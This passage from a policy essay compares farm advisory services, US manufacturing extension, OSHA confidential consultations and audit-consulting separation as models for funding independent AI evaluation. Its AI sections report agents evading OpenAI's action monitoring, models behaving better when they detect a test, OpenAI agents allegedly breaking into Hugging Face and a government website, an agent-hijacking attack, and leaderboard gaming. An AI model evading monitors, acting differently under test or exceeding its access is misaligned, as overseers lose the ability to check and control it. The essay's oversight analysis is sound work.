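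The same figures show why a commercial provider might exclude most farmers even if serving them cost almost nothing. In one version of the offer, about 87 of every 100 farmers would subscribe at 40 rupees, bringing in 3,480 rupees. Only 25 would subscribe at 190 rupees, but they would bring in 4,750 rupees. A provider maximising revenue would choose the higher price and exclude 62 farmers who would have paid 40 rupees.

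Costs fall as such services grow. Precision Agriculture for Development, a nonprofit, put the cost of a similar service in the Indian state of Odisha at about $2 per farmer per year, for almost 600,000 farmers. Cole has an interest in the idea's success because he co-founded the nonprofit and sits on its board, as he and Fernando disclose. Many farmers might be able to pay $2 a year themselves, but the poorest would still need a donor or a government to pay.

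Donor money can also pay for programmes that are too expensive to continue without it. In farmer field schools, which began with Asian rice growers, 20 to 25 farmers learn pest management over 9 to 12 half-day sessions. Anderson and Feder report that the training cost a lot per farmer, that graduates in the Philippines passed on little of what they learned, and that a study in Indonesia found no significant effect on yields or pesticide use. Donors nevertheless spread the schools to many other countries.

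### Advice from the seller

Many farmers get their advice from the shop that sells them seed and chemicals. They pay no separate fee, because the product's price includes the cost of the advice. A dealer is often nearby, knows the local pests and is open when a farmer finds insects on the crop. This advice costs governments almost nothing.

The dealer also earns more when the farmer buys more. In Gujarat, the phone service gave farmers another source of advice, and after a year they were about 7 percentage points less likely to rely on dealers for advice about cotton pesticides. But by the end of the second year, they were consulting dealers slightly more about cotton fertiliser. Independent advice may have replaced the dealer's advice on some subjects and led farmers to ask dealers better questions on others.

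A 2021 study by David Wuepper, Nikolaus Roleff and Robert Finger compared Swiss fruit growers who faced the same invasive fly. Those advised by public services were 9% to 10% more likely to use preventive measures, such as nets and early harvesting. Those with private advisers were 8% to 9% more likely to use synthetic insecticides. Growers who already preferred chemicals may have sought out private advisers, so the advisers' incentives may not explain the whole difference. The pattern still gives some reason to doubt Anderson and Feder's general rule that advice tied to a product is best left to the private sector.

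The conflict is weaker when the adviser buys the farmer's crop. A company that contracts with farmers to grow vegetables for its factory loses money if the harvest fails, so it has good reason to give them sound advice, though less reason to tell them that a rival pays more.

To remove the conflict of interest, France banned companies from both selling pesticides and advising farmers on their use, starting in January 2021. In 2025, the French parliament relaxed the rule for distributors after complaints that there were too few independent advisers to replace them. A government that bans conflicted advice may therefore need to pay for an alternative first.

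### Keeping many providers working together

In a mixed system, someone has to bring new research to dozens of small providers, train their advisers and notice when nobody serves a district. A single state service did this work internally. Anderson and Feder warn that private advisers who update their skills individually lose the savings of training together. Contracting adds further work. Uganda, for example, needed a national secretariat, coordinators in every participating district and sub-county, and farmer groups that could supervise a contract.

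Local control of farm advice has had mixed results. When Colombia handed its extension service to local governments, staff numbers and costs rose, and links with research became harder to organise. In Guinea, by contrast, farmers' associations took over advisory work with some notable success. They were closer to farmers than officials were and could cover part of the cost from membership fees, although governments generally contributed too.

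Even when providers coordinate well, advice does not reach people whom no provider wants to serve. Feder and colleagues propose dividing the clients, so that larger farms pay for their own advice and public money goes to the others. This is difficult in practice. It is also difficult politically, because influential farmers who buy advice privately have less reason to defend the budget for everyone else.

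### Sharing the cost of advice to manufacturers

The Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP) applies the idea of farm extension to American factories. Congress created it in 1988, and NIST, the federal standards agency, runs it through a centre in every state and Puerto Rico. The centres are mostly nonprofits, universities or state agencies. Their staff or hired consultants help small and medium-sized manufacturers with problems such as reducing waste, meeting quality standards and choosing equipment.

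The federal government has recently spent about $175 million a year on the programme. Each centre must at least match its federal money with funds from state grants, clients' fees and other sources. A centre with a budget of $6 million might get $3 million from NIST, $1 million from its state and $2 million from the factories it advises.

A centre that charges fees has to offer something manufacturers value, and public money lets it charge less than a commercial consultant. But needing fee income also gives it a reason to prefer bigger factories, which can buy bigger projects. The original law limited federal funding to six years, on the assumption that centres could then do without it. Congress dropped that limit in 1998, which suggests that serving small firms had not become self-supporting.

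The evidence on results is fairly good for a programme that nobody has tested with a large randomised trial. Ronald Jarmin, an economist at the US Census Bureau, matched early clients to census records and estimated that their labour productivity grew between 3.4% and 16% more than at similar factories from 1987 to 1992. A 2018 study of later clients also found generally positive effects, with consistent gains at the smallest factories. Factories that seek help may already be better managed, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this.

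Shared funding has not protected the centres from politics. In April 2025, the Commerce Department told ten of them it would not renew their federal money, then restored it for the rest of the fiscal year after objections from Congress and manufacturers. The centres could not have raised fees quickly enough to replace half their budgets.

### Safety advice without a fine

Firms that ask the government for safety advice may fear that the adviser will report them. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which can fine employers for dangerous workplaces, deals with this by paying separate organisations, either state agencies or universities, to give confidential advice. The federal government covers about 90% of the cost, and the states pay the rest. Small and medium-sized firms pay nothing, and those with the most dangerous work get priority.

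A visit works roughly like this:

1. The employer asks for help and can limit the visit to one problem or part of the site.
2. The consultant inspects the workplace, talks to employees and explains the hazards to the employer.
3. The employer and consultant agree on a deadline for fixing each serious hazard. The employer must post the list of serious hazards where workers can see it.
4. The consultant issues no fines and does not normally tell OSHA's inspectors the firm's name or what the visit revealed.
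5. If the employer refuses to fix a serious hazard, the consultant must refer the case to the inspectors.

Confidentiality therefore has a limit, which the employer knows before asking for the visit. Without it, a firm could learn that a machine might kill someone, do nothing and keep the warning secret. OSHA also normally postpones routine inspections during a visit, but it will still respond to a death, an immediate danger or a worker's complaint.

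This design makes it safer for employers to ask for help, but also makes the programme hard for outsiders to judge. The public cannot read the reports, and firms that volunteer may already care more about safety than those that don't. In 2001, the Government Accountability Office found that OSHA lacked the data to show how well the programme was working. Researchers in Washington State compared workers' injury claims after different kinds of visit, and found clearer evidence that enforcement inspections reduced injuries than that consultations did. Some employers may also ask for advice only because they know an inspector could come later.

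## Which of these advisory models carry over to AI evaluation, and where do they fail to fit?

Government contracts, compulsory levies and public money for shared tools carry over to AI evaluation fairly well, though all need some changes. User fees and advice bundled with a sale do not, because both let developers reward the people who judge them. The advisory models fit much better when a small developer or a company that uses AI only wants help.

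### Who the work is for

A farm adviser works for the farmer, and nobody outside the farm needs to trust the advice. If the adviser recommends a seed that fails, the farmer loses money and can find another adviser. The farmer also wants to hear bad news, because an early warning of disease may save the crop.

An evaluator works mainly for people outside the developer, such as customers, insurers and regulators, who use its findings to decide whether to rely on the model. The developer may dislike those findings and prefer that nobody read them. So although repeat business is a fairly good sign in an adviser, it may indicate leniency in an evaluator.

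Kalkar, Chowdhury and two colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that current laws and bills confuse whom to evaluate with whose decisions the evidence should support. They want evaluations to help the organisations that use AI and the people it affects, as well as developers. The distinction is sound, though all four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and so may have an interest in a bigger role for outside evaluators.

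Farm advice and AI evaluation both serve the recipient and outsiders, but to different degrees. Advice about fertiliser matters to the town downstream as well as the farmer, and a developer often benefits from learning about a fault. But a farm service can do most of its job if only the farmer hears the advice, while outsiders cannot rely on an evaluation that only the developer reads.

### Other differences

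Frontier evaluation has a handful of very rich clients, whereas farm services have many clients with little money. The usual reason for a subsidy, that the client cannot afford the service, therefore does not apply to frontier evaluation. Having so few clients also gives each one great power over evaluators, while a farm adviser who refused one farmer's terms would have thousands of others to work for. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR in September 2026 that the companies "can almost dictate terms". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

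Developers also control what the evaluator can see. A farm adviser can walk the field and sample the soil, and the farmer has good reason to point out where the crop is failing. By contrast, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not query the OpenAI model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

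Advisers can keep their clients' secrets and still do their job well, but secrecy undermines an evaluator's main purpose. In summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found, among other faults, a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Similarly, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public information METR could publish.

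Findings about AI also go out of date quickly. Advice about when to plant may last for years, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Kalkar and colleagues put the average time between a leading developer's model releases at about two months and say a new version needs a fresh review.

Farm advice does more good as farmers pass it on to their neighbours, but AI tests lose value as they spread. If test questions reach a developer's training data, a model can score well by reproducing memorised answers, so NIST's 2026 testing programme uses data that developers could not have trained on.

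A developer can also game a test without seeing the questions, by entering many versions of a model and publicising the best score. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites research by Singh and colleagues, who found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Their simulations suggested that testing 20 variants raises the expected best score by about 50 points. Part of such a gain can be luck. If 20 variants are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will on average be almost 19 points above the variants' true level. An adviser might well recommend trying 20 versions and keeping the best, since that is sensible product development, but an evaluator should report all 20 scores.

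An adviser's observation doesn't affect how wheat grows, but some AI models may behave better when they detect a test. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned in a statement quoted by NPR that evaluators are losing the ability to test models without the models detecting that they are being watched.

Finally, a missed fault can harm people who have no connection with the developer or the evaluator. When farm advice is poor, it is usually the farmer who loses part of a harvest, although pesticides and polluted rivers are important exceptions. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government website. California sued the company in November, and ITPro reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations in a lawsuit, but they illustrate why a developer's satisfaction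 with its evaluator is weak evidence that the public is safe.

### How well each scheme fits

The table shows how well each model would work for arranging evaluations that outsiders will rely on. It covers the six farm models, the cost sharing used for American manufacturers and the confidential safety consultations for American employers.

| Model | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting | Yes, where the law guarantees access | The government chooses the evaluator and receives the full result |
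| Vouchers | With changes | Small developers may need the money, but should not choose who tests them |
| User fees | No | Frontier developers can afford the fee, but choosing the evaluator lets them reward leniency |
| Levy with matching | With changes | A levy separates payment from choice, provided developers do not control the spending |
| Donor-funded NGO | With changes | Donors can pay for work that developers would not buy, but developers still control access |
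| Advice with a sale | No | An evaluator that also sells the repair has a reason to please the buyer and to approve its own work |
| Cost sharing | With changes | Public money can pay for wider testing, but a need for fees would pull evaluators towards rich clients |
| Separated consultation | With changes | Confidentiality encourages developers to ask for help, but someone must be able to act on a dangerous fault |

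Contracting carries over best to AI evaluation because the government, as the client, can want to hear bad news. It still has to avoid buying the cheapest test. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that evaluators submit plans as bids, and that the buyer compare prices only among plans that meet its requirements for method, security and staff. Ugandan farmers helped choose their advisers, but AI developers should not help choose their evaluators, though they could reasonably object to one with a documented conflict of interest.

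The levy suits AI evaluation better than the matching funds do. Australia matches research spending partly to encourage growers to invest, and rich AI developers hardly need that encouragement. A better reason for a public contribution is to pay for work on subjects that developers would rather avoid, as Australia's unmatched grant does for fisheries. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's vehicle makers, may be a closer precedent than Australia's wool and fisheries schemes. Kalkar and colleagues note that its research and review committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other.

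User fees could work for AI evaluation if someone other than the AI company appointed the evaluator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, appoint the expert itself, and make the firm pay. The company creating the risk still bears the cost, which is the useful part of a user fee.

METR already receives donor funding, but according to NPR, it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Donor funding would not remove that incentive, even if it covered every salary at METR.

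Australia's levies and the phone service in Gujarat both suggest that public money for shared tools, which has no row of its own in the table, would work well. In Gujarat, one recorded message could serve any number of farmers. Testing software such as AISI's Inspect also costs almost nothing to share, and it can be written without any developer's secrets. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of a compulsory fund for methods, training and skills tests that everyone could use on equal terms. The main limit is that test questions should often stay private even when the software is free.

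### Where advice suits AI

Organisations that use AI are the closest counterpart to farmers. There are many of them, most did not build the model they use, and they usually want to know if it works badly. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI for at least one business function. A company that uses a model to draft emails may need only a short conversation with an adviser, but one that uses the same model to screen job applicants may also need an independent evaluation, because the applicants bear much of the risk.

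Researchers have started to develop methods for this kind of help. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University, propose a process for third-party assurance that they distinguish from an audit. They aim to give practical guidance on how an organisation designs, builds and deploys an AI system, as well as on the results.

An adviser to these organisations may still lack information from the company that built the system. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside developer for data about an algorithm it used and failed to give the state's auditor credible, complete and timely data. The EU AI Act reduces this problem by requiring developers of general-purpose models to share certain information with companies that build on them.

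Small developers also resemble small farms, because they may want expert help but cannot keep a biologist and a hacking specialist on staff. Cost sharing would suit them, provided the need for fees did not lead advisers to favour bigger clients, as it can at the centres for manufacturers.

Open-weight projects let anyone download the model, which largely removes the problems of access and secrecy because volunteers and academics can test it without asking permission. But the developer cannot recall the copies after it discovers a serious fault, so advice is most valuable before release. Confidential consultation modelled on the American workplace scheme would fit well, with one change. Many AI developers have no inspector to whom a consultant could refer an unfixed hazard, so they would have to agree in advance to let the consultant warn a named public body.

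### A voucher for a small developer's safety test

Here is an invented example of how a voucher could work. A company with 12 employees has adapted an open model to answer patients' questions about their medicines. It wants to sell the chatbot to hospitals, and a proper outside test costs $50,000.

The government limits vouchers to developers with annual revenue below $10 million whose products could seriously hurt someone. The company qualifies, but a similar company making a tool for holiday photos would not. A subsidiary of a large developer would not qualify either, because its parent can pay. The company must register the test publicly before testing begins, so that it cannot hide a bad result by withdrawing.

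The scheme keeps a list of approved evaluators and assigns the company one with medical expertise, in rotation, whereas an ordinary voucher would let the company choose. The company can object if the evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks the right skills. Connecticut could supply such a list, because a law passed in May 2026 lets the state approve up to five independent verification organisations for a pilot. Assigning the evaluator loses much of the appeal of vouchers, but the company still decides whether and when to apply.

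The voucher covers $40,000 and the company adds $10,000, the same 20% share that small firms had to contribute in the Manchester trial. The company pays its share to the scheme. Whatever the evaluation finds, the scheme pays the evaluator $15,000 when it approves the test plan, $20,000 when it receives the data and transcripts, and $15,000 when it receives the final report.

In 400 test conversations about children's medicines, the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose six times. The company and the scheme receive the full report, and the company gets 30 days to fix the problem. The scheme then pays the evaluator for a second test with new questions. If the company refuses to fix the problem, the scheme informs the health regulator.

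If the second test finds no dangerous doses in another 400 conversations, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.75%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. The public statement should therefore give the number of conversations and the version tested, not just say that the chatbot passed. It should also expire when the company changes the underlying model. A hospital could use the statement when deciding whether to buy the chatbot, but it would still need to check how its own patients used it.

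If the government issued 200 vouchers and developers behaved like the Dutch firms that won research vouchers, developers would use 180 of them, at a cost of $7.2 million, and 160 of the tests would not otherwise have happened. That is $45,000 of public money per additional test, before retests and administration. Developers might be less eager than the Dutch firms, because a safety test can produce bad publicity. A government could encourage them by preferring tested products when it buys AI.

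If the company wanted help repairing its chatbot, it could use a second voucher for confidential advice. It could safely choose its own adviser, provided the adviser had no part in the test.

### Why auditors may not sell many consulting services

An evaluator that also advises the developer may have to judge its own work. Suppose it recommends a filter to stop a chatbot from suggesting dangerous drug doses, and later tests the chatbot. If the filter fails, an honest report will embarrass the evaluator as well as the developer. The developer may also pay more for the advice than for the test, which gives the evaluator another reason to please it.

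The United States faced a similar problem in accounting, most famously at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Section 201 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 bars audit firms from selling certain services to a company while they audit it, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets, running the company's internal audit, and performing management functions. An auditor can still sell those services to other companies. It can also give tax advice to a company it audits if the board's audit committee approves in advance.

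*The Effect Of Non-Audit Services On Independent Auditor Judgment* (Kizirian and Sargsyan, 2016) summarises the case for the ban on consulting for audit clients. Auditors are supposed to report to shareholders on managers' performance, but those managers decide whether to buy consulting from the same firm. The opposing argument is that consulting teaches auditors about the company and helps them audit it better.

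The evidence that the ban improved audits is weaker than the ban's fame suggests. Kizirian and Sargsyan examined the files of 78 audits that one office of a large firm conducted from 1996 to 1999, before the ban. Auditors judged the risk of a misstatement to be lower when their firm had worked on the client's financial information systems, but not when it had sold the client other services. The researchers conclude that consulting did not improperly bias the auditors, because better systems can reasonably be expected to reduce risk.

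The same result could also mean that auditors trust their colleagues' work too readily. The study cannot show which explanation is right, because none of the 78 audits was known to have failed. Kizirian and Sargsyan also report that earlier research generally did not link consulting to less independent audits, although one prominent study found signs that companies buying more consulting manipulated their earnings.

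*Auditor Independence and Earnings Quality* finds some evidence that auditor independence improves the quality of companies' reported earnings. But its results suggest that the ban could add little, because requiring companies to disclose what they paid their auditors had already achieved the available gains.

Separation can also be expensive. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) describes a study of companies that stopped buying tax services from their auditors after the Act, even though the law still allowed them to. Their switching costs were short-lived but large. One of the researchers, Professor Cook of Texas Tech, said these costs would be a pure loss if giving up the services did not make auditors more independent.

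The case for separation is stronger in AI than this mixed record might suggest. American auditors work under detailed standards and a real risk of lawsuits, which may have limited the bias found in the research on them. AI evaluators have few such checks. The Indian credit rating agencies that favoured companies buying their other services may be a better guide to the risk in AI.

Kalkar and colleagues draw on Sarbanes–Oxley to argue that verification organisations should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Under their rule, evaluators could still advise other companies. A complete ban on consulting could drive some experts out of evaluation, which already has few. Regulators could also require evaluators to disclose all their income from each developer, which would cost little and could start immediately.

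Accenture's evaluation of Anthropic's models shows why disclosure is needed. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies. NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation work did not address the possible conflict of interest.

### Goodfire's work at OpenAI

Goodfire is one of the four "assessors" that OpenAI announced in November 2026, but much of its work looks like advice. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, gives Goodfire's main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes Goodfire's terms as the vaguest of the four.

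This work may be very useful, because OpenAI can act on a discovery much more easily during training than after release. But OpenAI presented all four pilots as support for its promise, in the White House accord, to accept independent assessments of its safety controls, so readers could easily assume that Goodfire is checking OpenAI's models on their behalf.

Debugging can also make a later check with the same tools less reliable. If OpenAI adjusts a model until Goodfire's tools no longer show a problem, the adjustments may have hidden the problem without removing it. A different evaluator with different tools should make the final check, and OpenAI should describe Goodfire's work as technical help.

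Apollo Research also works on both improving and assessing models. Its *Scheming research* lists a study of training models not to scheme alongside its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the system card. Published research is less of a conflict than a private repair contract, since other experts can criticise it. But if a developer used a training method that Apollo helped design, someone else should test whether the method worked.

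### The reply that evaluators learn by helping

Defenders of combined work can point to successes. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and learned how the system was built. CAISI later found two new security faults, which it first thought attackers could not use. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI chose this example to illustrate a good partnership, so it is not a random sample, but CAISI would probably have struggled to do the same with only brief access from outside.

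Charnock and colleagues also argue that evaluators inside a developer get richer information, can investigate unexpected findings more easily, and can help find and fix weaknesses before they cause an incident. During METR's first three-week exercise at Anthropic, one person found several previously unknown weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its agents.

A definition from the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo, which Kizirian and Sargsyan quote, shows what is at stake. The quality of an audit depends on the chance *d* that the auditor discovers a problem and the chance *r* that the auditor reports it after discovering it. The chance that readers learn of the problem is

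*d* · *r*

In an invented example, an evaluator that does not help the developer finds 60% of serious faults and reports 95% of those, so readers learn of 57%. If helping the developer raises the discovery rate to 80%, readers learn of more faults only if the evaluator still reports more than about 71% of what it finds. Helping could therefore be worthwhile even if it made the evaluator somewhat less frank. But Kizirian and Sargsyan add that a loss of independence can reduce discovery, because an auditor who wants to please a client may plan a weaker search.

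Most of the learning in these AI examples came from close access and looking for faults, neither of which requires the evaluator to sell repairs. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator describe each serious fault and the evidence needed to show that the developer has fixed it. The developer would then design the repair, with a separate adviser if it wanted one, and the evaluator would test the result. When METR and Redwood published a summary in October of their work on OpenAI's monitoring system, OpenAI had told them it had fixed all the faults affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes, CNA reported.
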